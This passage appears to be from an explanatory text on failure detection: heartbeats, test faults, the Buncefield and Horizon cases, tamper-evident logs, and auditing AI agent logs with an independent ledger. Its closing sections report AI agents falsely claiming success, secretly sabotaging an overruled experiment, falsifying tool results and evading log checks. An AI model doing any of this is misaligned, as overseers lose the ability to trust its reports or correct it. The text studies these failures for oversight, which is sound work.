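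The ZooKeeper incident was a gray failure, like Azure's case of heartbeats that bypassed a broken network. Huang and colleagues also give severe slowdowns, randomly lost network packets and unreliable disks as examples. Such faults rarely stop a program completely, so it still passes a check for signs of life. Where the check runs also matters. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that works perfectly for the probes inside its data center while an overloaded firewall keeps its users out for an hour.

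A heartbeat is therefore more useful if the program has to do some real work before sending it. The administrator's script could restore one customer's record from the new copy, compare it with the live database and send the heartbeat only if they match. An empty file with the right date would then stop the heartbeat. Because the script compares only one record, damage elsewhere in the file could still go unnoticed.

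Writing good checks by hand takes time, and programmers have to guess where the program will get stuck. Lou and colleagues built a tool, OmegaGen, that generates checks from the program's own code. It cuts the program down to the operations most likely to hang or fail, such as disk writes and waits for a lock, and creates watchdogs that carry out similar operations while the program runs. Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures from six large systems. The watchdogs detected 20 of them, typically within about four seconds, and located the faulty part in 18.

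Colyer (2020), in *Understanding, detecting and localizing partial failures in large system software*, reports a harder test on the latest version of ZooKeeper. Random fault injection triggered 16 failures, and the watchdogs detected 13 of them. The watchdogs also exposed a bug unknown to the developers, who then fixed it. The checks slowed the systems by 5% to 7%. These are good results for an automatic method, but the samples are small. With 13 detections out of 16, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 54% and 96%.

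OmegaGen checks for operations that hang or fail, but some faults involve neither. A storage system might confirm that it has deleted a file and still show the file to other users the next day. Lou later studied these *silent semantic failures*, in which a system violates its guarantees without reporting an error, and built Oathkeeper, a tool that uses past failures to find new ones. Oathkeeper needs a record of past failures, so it probably helps most with mistakes that resemble earlier ones. Gray failure is still a problem in industry. Huang and colleagues presented cases from Azure at a conference in 2024, seven years after the original paper.

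### Test faults and how often to run them

A smoke detector's heartbeat can show that its battery works, but checking that it will detect a fire requires smoke. A *test fault* is a harmless fault that someone introduces on purpose to see whether the alarm is raised. In the backup example, the administrator could move the night's copy to another folder before the script runs and wait for the email.

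How often she should do this depends on how often the reporter dies without anyone noticing. Let λ be the rate of such undetected failures per hour, and *T* the number of hours between tests. Between two tests, the reporter dies with a probability of about λ*T*. If it dies at a random moment, it stays dead for half the interval on average before the next test reveals it. The average share of time for which it is dead, its *unavailability*, is therefore about

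λT / 2

With λ = 0.00001, the reporter runs for about 11 years on average before it dies.

| Interval between tests | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 4.4% |
| One month (730 hours) | 0.4% |
| One week (168 hours) | 0.08% |
| One day (24 hours) | 0.01% |

The approximation holds when λ*T* is small. For yearly tests, the exact figure is 4.3%. If faults in the monitored system are equally likely at any time, this unavailability is the *q* in the earlier formulas, so testing monthly instead of yearly cuts *q* by a factor of 12 without improving the reporter.

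The formula also assumes that a test reveals every way the reporter can die. Suppose it reveals only 80% of them, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the reporter after ten years. With monthly tests, failures the test can reveal would leave the reporter dead about 0.3% of the time, and hidden ones nearly 9%. A yearly test that revealed every failure would leave it dead for about half as long, on average, as this monthly one.

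A tester may accidentally leave the reporter disabled, and if the chance of this is *r* per test, it adds about *r* to the unavailability. With *r* = 1% and monthly tests, the reporter is dead about 1.4% of the time instead of 0.4%. Daily tests would still leave it dead about 1% of the time, so beyond a certain point, making the test safer helps more than testing more often.

### The high-level switch at Buncefield

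The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had an alarm that a test could disable. On the evening of 10 December 2005, gasoline began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and could trigger three alarms there as the tank filled. In case the gauge failed, the tank also had an independent switch near the top, which was supposed to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm.

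*Buncefield* (COMAH Competent Authority, 2011), the British regulators' report, describes what followed. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the display kept showing the same level while the tank filled. All three alarms relied on that reading, so they did not sound. The independent switch also failed. By 5:37 a.m. gasoline was pouring from the roof vents, and it formed a vapor cloud about 360 meters across. Tanker drivers and passersby raised the alarm. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and the five-day fire injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because the neighboring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

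The switch was less than 18 months old, and the maintenance contractor had tested it periodically. A lever on top made this possible without filling the tank. Its three positions explain the failure:

| Position of the lever | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm, as a full tank would |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lever had a lowered position because other customers used the same model to detect a nearly empty tank. That position had no purpose at Buncefield. The manufacturer supplied a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but didn't make the padlock's purpose clear. The contractor's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After a test they left the lever either in the lowered position or free to fall into it.

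Raising the lever set off the alarm whatever position the lever had been in before, so the switch passed the test even when it had been useless for months. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued in 2006, warns that such a switch can be inoperative and still appear "functioning normally when tested". In the formula, *r* was high, and no later test could reveal the damage. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a padlock, which someone has to remember to fit.

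The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. The supervisors had not entered these incidents in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level failed to change as expected during filling. Such a check would have detected this fault, which an ordinary heartbeat check would miss because a stuck gauge still sends a reading.

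The gauge and the switch were separate devices, so the tank nominally had two independent protections. But the same contractor looked after both, and the site's managers never considered the weakness of the two together. The regulators reasonably put most of the blame on management, including heavy workloads and poor control of the incoming fuel. Even with those problems, a working switch would probably have stopped the overflow that night, since it was meant to close the valves without any action by the supervisors.

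### What a test should cover

A test fault should enter the fault channel where a real fault would, and the test should end only when the person who has to act has received the report and knows what to do. An administrator who moves last night's backup so that the script reports it missing tests the script, the mail server, the inbox and her own response. If she only ran the script by hand and read its output, she would miss a mail server that rejects the message, as GitLab's did. FirstEnergy's IT staff made a similar mistake when they restarted the alarm server and checked only that its programs were running.

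At Buncefield, the control room screen had a red emergency "stop" button that nobody had connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. Trying it once, when a brief interruption of the fuel supply would do no harm, would have shown that it didn't work.

Buncefield also shows that a test must end with someone confirming that the reporter is back in its normal state. The administrator has to move the copy back, check that the next heartbeat arrives on time, and turn back on any alarms she muted for the test. Ideally, a second person checks that everything has been restored, since someone who misunderstood the lever the first time is likely to misunderstand it again.

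Testers cannot introduce some faults from outside the system. Koopman testified that no amount of ordinary driving shows what a car does when one bit of its memory flips, because testers have to modify the system to flip it. Engineers call deliberately introducing faults *fault injection*, and researchers have automated it for large software systems. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024) presents Legolas, a tool that adds hooks to a program's code and uses them to inject subtle faults at well-chosen moments. Legolas found 20 new bugs in six popular systems that their developers had already tested extensively. Each bug disabled part of a service.

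Even automated tests cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Barr points out that 24 tasks can die in more than 16 million combinations, and the car can be doing different things when each combination occurs. Koopman compared the roughly one million hours he believed Toyota had spent on test drives with the 145 million hours that a single year's Camrys are driven annually. A fault that occurs once in 20 million hours would probably never appear in the tests but would occur in those cars about seven times a year.

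If the administrator's reporter passes 52 weekly tests in a row, she can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5.6% of faults like the ones she introduced. A reporter that notices every missing file may still accept every damaged one, so she should vary the test fault and sometimes use a truncated file or one from the wrong database.

The result means even less if the system treats tests differently from real faults. Volkswagen designed its defeat device to do this, but it can also happen by accident. If a monitoring program has a separate rule for messages from the test account, a weekly test can keep succeeding while the rule for everyone else is broken. Similarly, a test from an ordinary customer's account would have missed Anthropic's classifier gap. Test faults should use the same accounts and routes as real faults, and occur at times that neither the system nor its operator can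 predict.

People also behave differently when they know a test is coming, so some tests should be unannounced. But if real faults occur on 1% of nights and a test runs every week, about 93% of the administrator's alarms will be tests, and she might start to assume that every alarm is one. She can avoid this by asking a colleague to introduce the test faults and to tell her it was a test only after she has looked for the missing copy.

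## Logs written by the system they describe

A test fault shows whether an alarm works today, but not what the system did last year. For that, people have to rely on a log that the system usually wrote itself. If a bug or an intruder can change entries or keep events out of the log, readers may not be able to tell.

### The Horizon records

In late 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer accounting system supported by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, counted their cash and stock at the end of each trading period and entered the totals. Horizon compared these with the totals it had calculated from the branch's transactions. If the counted total was lower, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference, or agree to pay it later if it was more than £150, before the branch could open for the next period. About 1,000 subpostmasters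 faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

The fullest public account of Horizon's records is *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court judgment in a case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published a copy. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found a material risk that Horizon itself had caused shortfalls in branch accounts between 2000 and 2017. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in those accounts. Some bugs went unnoticed for years, and Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to them. The experts on both sides agreed that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust.

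Subpostmasters could see a shortfall but often could not find its cause. They could access their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and had to print them on till rolls. Although they were the people most likely to notice a fault, they had no way to mark a figure in Horizon as disputed, which the system's chief architect described as a deliberate design choice. They could phone a helpline, but the figure stayed in the accounts.

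The Post Office had access to better evidence than it used. Fujitsu kept an audit store, which was supposed to hold an unchangeable record of everything done at the counter, down to single keystrokes. In disputes, the Post Office relied on management data, a copy of the transactions in a separate system that did not show all keystrokes. It had to request the audit data from Fujitsu, which charged for requests beyond a yearly allowance.

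A case from Lepton in October 2012 shows why this mattered. According to the management data, the subpostmaster had reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 phone bill. He paid the Post Office the money but denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. An engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser points out that nobody would have discovered the error if the subpostmaster had paid and let the matter drop.

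Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Its witnesses accepted that an inserted transaction could look like the subpostmaster's own. The whole of one support team held a powerful access role that, according to Fujitsu's internal documents, it was not supposed to have. Fujitsu's log of such privileged users was poor throughout:

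| Period | What the log recorded |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | There was no log |
| 2009 to July 2015 | Only when a user logged on and off |
| After July 2015 | Too little to be useful evidence of remote access, both experts agreed |

Staff used the powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or nearly once per working day. The court learned very little about what they did with it, and nobody can now say how often Fujitsu altered a branch's figures. Staff had separate forms for documenting changes, but they filled in many of them afterwards, and the person who requested a change often also monitored it.

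The audit store was better evidence than the management data, but it was not independent, because Fujitsu ran both the store and the live accounts. It also had gaps and duplicate entries. A write-once store protects entries from later changes, but it would preserve false transactions as well as genuine ones.

These findings are strong evidence of what the records could not show, because many rest on agreements between the opposing experts or admissions by Fujitsu's staff. They do not establish what caused any particular subpostmaster's shortfall. The inquiry concluded in its first volume, published in July 2025, that Post Office bosses "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July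 2026 that the other five volumes, which cover Horizon's history from the beginning, were still some months away.

### The hash chain

Nobody outside Fujitsu could check whether someone had changed an old Horizon record. A *tamper-evident log* lets a reader detect later changes to its entries. It relies mainly on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives that hash.

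In a *hash chain*, the system stores a hash with each entry and calculates it from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

Suppose the backup server logs how many customer records it copies each night. To keep the arithmetic simple, let H(a, b) be the last three digits of 31a + 37b, where a is the previous hash and b is the new count, and let h(0) be 0. On the first night the server copies 412 records, and 31 × 0 + 37 × 412 = 15,244 gives a hash of 244. On the second night the copy fails, so the server logs 0, and 31 × 244 + 37 × 0 = 7,564 gives 564. On the third night it copies 415 records, and 31 × 564 + 37 × 415 = 32,839 gives 839.

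Later, somebody who wants to hide the failure changes the 0 to 414:

| Night | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Correct hash for the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 244 | 412 | 244 |
| 2 | 0 | 564 | 414 | 882 |
| 3 | 415 | 839 | 415 | 697 |

If he changes only the entry, it no longer matches the stored hash of 564. If he also replaces that hash with 882, the third night's hash is wrong, because it should now be 697. If he deletes the second night's entry instead, the third night's hash would have to be 919. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every hash from that point to the end of the log.

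It is easy to find two texts with the same hash when a function has only 1,000 possible results. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results and for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

But hash functions are public, so an intruder who controls the server can recalculate the whole chain in moments. The altered log is then consistent, and only someone who had written down 839 would notice that the log now ends in 697. Detecting the change requires either a secret that the intruder can't obtain or a copy of the original hash that he can't reach.

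### Keys that change over time

The server can use a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry, so that nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. If the key never changes, an intruder who takes over the server can use it to forge any entry. Replacing the key after every entry and destroying the old one protects earlier entries, a property known as *forward integrity*. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described it in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey used changing keys in a log design published in 1999.

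Before the log starts, the server and the storage company agree on a first key, K(1). The server uses it to tag the first entry, then calculates the next key and erases the old one:

K(i + 1) = H(K(i))

The storage company keeps a copy of K(1), from which it can work out all the later keys and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in on the third night, before the server has written that night's entry, finds K(3). He can calculate K(4) and forge every entry from the third night on, but he can't work backwards to K(2), so he can't write a new entry for the second night that would pass the check.

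He can still delete entries. The storage company can detect a gap in the middle because the tag after the gap doesn't match the key it expects. If he deletes everything after the first night and adds nothing, the remaining log is valid but short, and the company will notice only if it knows how many entries there should be. With one entry due every night, the log also serves as a heartbeat. The method also depends on the server erasing its old keys. If K(1) survives in an old backup of the server, an intruder who finds it can rewrite the entire log.

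Schneier and Kelsey also point out that once an intruder fully controls the machine, no such method can ensure that new entries are true, though it can still protect the entries already written. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) adopt the same limit for their own system in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Keys that change over time could have exposed a later edit to an old Horizon transaction, but not a false transaction that staff inserted as a new entry, because the system would have given it a valid tag like any other.

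### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

To check a single entry in a plain chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs that entry and every entry after it. This is slow for a log with a million entries, and it forces the owner to disclose entries unrelated to the dispute.

A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. Take four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d:

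P = H(a, b)
Q = H(c, d)
root = H(P, Q)

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the owner gives the auditor that entry, d and P. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, calculates Q from c and d, calculates the root from P and Q, and compares the result with the root she already has. She never sees the other three entries. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash, so a log of 100 entries needs seven hashes and a log of a million needs 20.

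The root is useful only if the auditor did not get it from the log's owner on the day of the dispute. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the latest hash or root that another party holds. The administrator could have the server send its latest hash to the storage company every morning. Anyone who later rewrote an entry covered by that hash would produce a chain that no longer matched the storage company's copy. Entries written since the last checkpoint are still unprotected.

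Bindschaedler and colleagues combine these methods in the Agent Flight Recorder, which logs the actions of AI agents. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree from every 100 of them, and calculates from each tree's root M(t) a value that also depends on the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

It then publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party can rewrite. The published value reveals nothing about the events. If an agent acts once a second, up to 100 seconds of its log are unprotected at any time, or up to ten seconds with batches of ten. At the prices the researchers assumed, publishing the values for 100,000 events costs $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Using batches of ten raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. The full system takes about 48 microseconds to record a typical event,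 which is negligible compared with most agent actions.

Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that two firms that already trust the same auditor or time-stamping service can store their checkpoints with it. The blockchain is for organizations that get into a dispute without having agreed on a neutral party beforehand. If the log's owner loses or withholds the entries, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed.

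### Which alterations each layer catches

To test the system, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight of them spread through the log and two at the very end. They tried four kinds of tampering and counted how many of the ten attempts each set of protections detected:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside checkpoint |
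|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forked log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The plain chain missed one edit and one deletion, both at the last entry. Each entry in this system contains the hash of the one before it, so no later hash can reveal a change to the last entry. In the three-night example, each hash is stored beside its own entry, so an intruder who altered the third night would have to replace one hash but would be just as hard to detect. The Merkle tree makes changes to the last entry detectable because the system calculates the root of a finished batch from all its entries, including the last.

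The figure of nine out of ten overstates how well the plain chain works. To be caught that often, the simulated intruder must have altered an entry and left all the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who recalculated them would have escaped every time, and one who could also replace the stored Merkle roots would have got past the second layer too. Only the outside checkpoint protects against an intruder who does both. The tests mainly confirm that the program does what the mathematics predicts, and are little evidence of how often real intruders would be caught.

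In a *forked log*, the operator keeps two versions that are identical up to some point and then differ. The operator might show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Each version has its own valid hashes, so neither reader can find anything wrong with her copy. If both compare their copies with the same published checkpoint, at most one will match. The checkpoint has to be the same for everyone, because an operator who sends checkpoints privately can send each reader a different one.

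### A log can be intact and incomplete

All these methods protect entries only after the system has written them. Suppose the backup server never writes an entry for the failed second night. It calculates the third night's hash directly from the first night's, and both hashes in the log, 244 and 919, are correct. The administrator might notice the missing date, but only because she knows that a backup is due every night. Most events don't follow a schedule, so nobody knows how many entries to expect. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in it.

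The problem is especially serious for AI agents. The *agent harness*, the software that runs a language model as an agent and passes on its tool calls, usually writes the only log of what the agent did. Many of these logs lack basic protection against tampering. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they attacked.

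Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that even a log with perfect integrity can't show that an agent followed a rule. Suppose a firm states that its agent sends external emails only with a person's approval. In one case, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it sends the same two and a third without approval, but leaves the third out of its log. The two logs are identical, and so are their signatures, hash chains and checkpoints. An auditor who reads only the log therefore has to give the same verdict in both cases. "True" would be wrong in the second case and "false" would be wrong in the first, so she can only conclude that the log doesn't settle the question.

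An outside checkpoint doesn't help, because it commits the firm only to the entries the firm chose to write. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that was written by someone the firm's agent team doesn't control and that would have shown the third email.

Zhao gives an invented example with three such writers. The agent keeps its own log. An authorization server records each permission, or grant, that a person approves, including the recipient and a hash of the attachment. All external email must pass through a mail gateway, which records what it delivers. The claim is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had already approved a matching grant.

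| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Mail gateway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a grant | Approved at 10:02:11 for this recipient and attachment | Delivered at 10:02:15 | Approved |
| Second | Confirmation in the agent's own chat window | Complete log, no grant | Delivered | Not approved |
| Third | No grant named | Log for that hour lost | Not stated | Can't be decided |
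| Fourth | No entry | No grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Can't be decided |

The second email disproves the claim for the whole month. The agent's log contains a confirmation, but the agent's own interface wrote it, and the firm's policy requires a grant from the authorization server. The third email may have been granted approval that was never recorded, so calling it a violation would be a mistake.

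The fourth email is the clearest example of how an intact log may be incomplete. The signatures and hashes in the agent's log are all valid, but the log lists three emails and the gateway delivered four. The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. She could tell if the gateway had recorded which program sent each email.

A single proven violation disproves a claim about "every" action, but proving the claim requires evidence that nothing is missing. The proof is simple and rests on strong assumptions, including that the outside writers are accurate and that the firm may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao did not test the method on a real agent. In practice, an auditor can use it to decide when to stop examining signatures and start looking for another record.

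### A ledger outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea by running five coding-agent harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, some modeled on real production incidents. The agents used models from three companies, and each run lasted at most seven minutes.

In one experiment, the aider harness was modified to falsify its own log while it was running. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness also protected the log with a hash chain, which was valid in all 28 runs because the harness had calculated it over the falsified entries.

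Meanwhile, a separate program kept its own account, which Dai and colleagues call the ledger. It was placed at two points that no harness can avoid. One was the connection to the model, where it recorded every request and reply. The other was the computer's operating environment, where it recorded every process that started and every file that changed. To find the false entries, the researchers reconciled the two accounts, comparing them in both directions:

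```
for each item in ledger:
    if item not in harness_log:
        report("left out", item)

for each item in harness_log:
    if item not in ledger:
        report("added or changed", item)
```

The first loop found all 14 omissions, and the second found all 14 invented sentences. Comparing in only one direction would have missed half of these errors.

The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the harness rejects the reply and prompts for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, this and a similar fault left gaps in the logs of 19 out of 28 runs, although each log looked complete. Across 365 unaltered logs from all the harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.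 They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The 28 planted falsehoods were an easy test, since the researchers knew what to look for. For a harder test, they altered one item in each of 115 logs that they had not used to develop the method. The comparison caught 109 of the alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals, because harnesses log some harmless text that never reaches the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such text, only one false alarm remained, which proves little because they had already seen the logs.

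They therefore fixed all the rules in advance and did 84 new runs of three of the harnesses, using another company's model. This time the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed items raised no false alarms on the 84 clean logs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 4%. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the clean logs, but these had real gaps left by SWE-agent.

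Finally, they gave a language model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. It found one weakness. The check accepted genuine sentences copied from elsewhere in the log, because those sentences did appear in the ledger. All 35 such attempts succeeded. After a one-line change that let each sentence in the ledger account for only one in the log, the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The stricter check also flagged two of 21 clean logs from one harness.

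### How well readers detect false records

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could do without the ledger by giving the logs to three language models and to human volunteers. The models named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at noticing that someone had altered the log.

The last column below is calculated from the other two using the formula from the storage company's damaged files, assuming that one log in ten is altered.

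| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Human volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 29% |
| Comparison with the ledger, rules fixed in advance | 97% | 0% | probably above 75% |

The ledger's figures come from a different set of logs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for the difference in logs to explain. Gemini caught the most alterations of any reader, but it also flagged about two in five of the clean logs. The researchers chose alterations that were hard to spot, so readers might do better on more obvious ones.

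Omissions were the hardest to notice. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected seven of the 14 logs with a missing reply and five of 13 honest ones, which is little better than guessing. DeepSeek rejected eight of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude detected all 14 invented sentences when asked this question, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted them as the agent's own report.

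The models also overestimated their evidence. The researchers asked them to quote the passages behind each answer and to say whether anything other than the agent's own words supported it. The models said yes 18 to 55 percentage points more often than they should have. Adding the ledger to the material hardly changed how often they named the fault. The researchers did not ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a model might still be useful for that. But a short program that compares two lists needs less computation and does not depend on the model's judgment.

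### What two records cannot settle

When two records differ, one of them is wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show which. The Post Office reconciled Horizon with the records of its clients, such as banks, and issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts each year from 2006, according to the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. About one in four of the Santander corrections that subpostmasters disputed were wrong. Subpostmasters' cash counts also served as a second record, but when a count disagreed with Horizon, the Post Office tended to blame the branch. As late as 2016, its solicitors wrote that investigations "consistently pointed towards human error or dishonest conduct".

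Some actions may be missing from both records. If the two records miss events independently, their overlap can be used to estimate how many. Suppose 80 emails appear in both the agent's log and the gateway's, 10 only in the gateway's and 4 only in the agent's. The agent's log contains 80 of the gateway's 90 emails, or 89%. If it contains the same share of all emails, its 84 entries imply a total of 94.5. The two logs together list 94, so about half an email is estimated to be missing from both. Demographers use this method to estimate how many people a census missed.

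The estimate is worthless if something keeps an email out of both records at once, because the number missing from both could then be anything. For example, an agent that sends a file through a private webmail account, from a program its harness doesn't log, leaves no entry in either the harness's record or the gateway's. The only protection is to block every route that doesn't pass through an outside recorder. In their runs with rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues cut each agent off from the network except through the program that kept the ledger, and no outside connection succeeded.

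Two records are also of little use if the same party can change both, or if their writers cooperate. Whoever ran the ledger in these experiments could have rewritten it to match a false log. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model company's copies of all 708 exchanges from the same runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A forger would also have needed the company's help, which makes fraud harder. However, a third writer can also be careless or be persuaded to help, and not every model company keeps such copies.

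Two complete and accurately kept records can agree on something false. If a model replies that all tests have passed, the log and the ledger both contain the reply, which proves only that the model wrote it. Similarly, the authorization server in Zhao's example can show that somebody approved an email, but not that they had read the attachment.

Dai and colleagues built a case in which the harness also gave the model false results. When a test failed, the harness changed the output to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The false result therefore appeared in both the log and the ledger's record of the model's messages, so comparing the two did not reveal the change. The other half of the ledger recorded each test program's exit code, which still indicated failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failed test to hide, with no false alarms in 14 honest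 runs. But because that half recorded only the exit code and not the output, it could not have revealed a false figure in the results of a program that exited normally.

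## AI agents that report on their own work

Suppose the administrator asks an AI agent to do the nightly backup by copying all 12 tables of the customer database, checking the copies and telling her the result. One night the connection drops after nine tables. The agent tries again without success, then fills the gap with three files from last week's backup. The administrator does get a report this time, but in it the agent falsely claims, "All 12 tables backed up and checked."

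The old script could send only one message, which it sent when a particular check failed. The agent does the work, decides what counts as finished and describes the result in its own words. If it wrongly concludes that last week's files are good enough, both the backup and the report will be wrong, so its judgment is a common cause of failure for the two.

Training can make an agent's reports less reliable. Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a false claim of success scores as well as real success, training rewards the false claim too. An agent with broad permissions may also have access to the machine that stores the record of its actions.

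### Four records of one task

That night's backup leaves at least four records:

| Record | Writer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary | The model, for the user | 12 tables copied and checked |
| Written reasoning | The model, as it works | Three tables timed out, and last week's files should do |
| Harness log | The agent harness | The commands, the timeouts and the copying of three old files |
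| List of files received | The storage company | 12 files, three of them identical to last week's |

Most users read only the summary. The written reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is text that a model produces before it acts or answers. It is the only record that can reveal whether the agent knew about the gap, but the model writes it and may leave out what actually drove a decision. The harness log comes from ordinary software, but that software often runs on a machine the agent can reach. The storage company's list is the only independent record.

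A false summary may be an honest mistake, an omission or a deliberate misstatement. Most published error rates combine the three, because telling them apart requires evidence about what information the model had.

### How often agents misreport their work

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) compares how often two of its reasoning models deceived users about what they had done or seen:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
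|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an impossible element | 47.4% | 16.5% |
| Questions about images that testers had removed | 86.7% | 9.0% |
| Conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The first two tests produce high rates because the only honest answer is to admit failure. In practice, an agent's claims of success become less reliable as more of its tasks are impossible, so they are least reliable on the hardest work, where the user probably needs them most. Suppose that 5% of tasks are impossible, and that the agent falsely claims success on 16.5% of those and completes all the others. Its claims of success are then wrong 0.9% of the time. If half of the tasks are impossible, they are wrong 14% of the time.

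Newer models have replaced both of these, and more recent tests give agents a reason to hide something. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the agent runs experiments for an AI company and objects to one, but the project leader overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed an input so that the experiment had no effect. It then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully" without errors, which was literally true. It admitted the change when the leader asked whether the summary had left anything out.

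Gemini made secret changes in 11 of 20 runs and open but unauthorized ones in eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made a secret change in one of its 20 runs. The ten other models made no secret changes in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly. The differences between models are less certain than they look, because Lynch and colleagues searched for a scenario that provoked this behavior and refined it partly on Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. A model that made no secret changes in 20 runs could still make them about 14% of the time.

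An agent can also damage records without any motive of its own. In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 deleted a suspicious payment from a company's file because its user asked it to.

Figures from monitoring are far lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports clearly dishonest behavior in under 0.0002% of completions, or fewer than two in a million. A completion is a single model output, and a long task may contain hundreds. At 500 completions per task, that rate could still mean dishonesty in as many as one task in 1,000. The figure also includes only dishonesty that the monitor recognized. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, says the model sometimes falsifies the results of failed tools during difficult tasks.

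METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, catalogs such behavior in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The catalog mentions more than 100 solutions from METR's own tests that METR judged to be cheating. It also includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. For those 24, the public depends on the developers to report on themselves, so a company with many entries may be more open than its rivals.

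Outside reviewers can also depend on the organization they are reviewing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### Training models to confess

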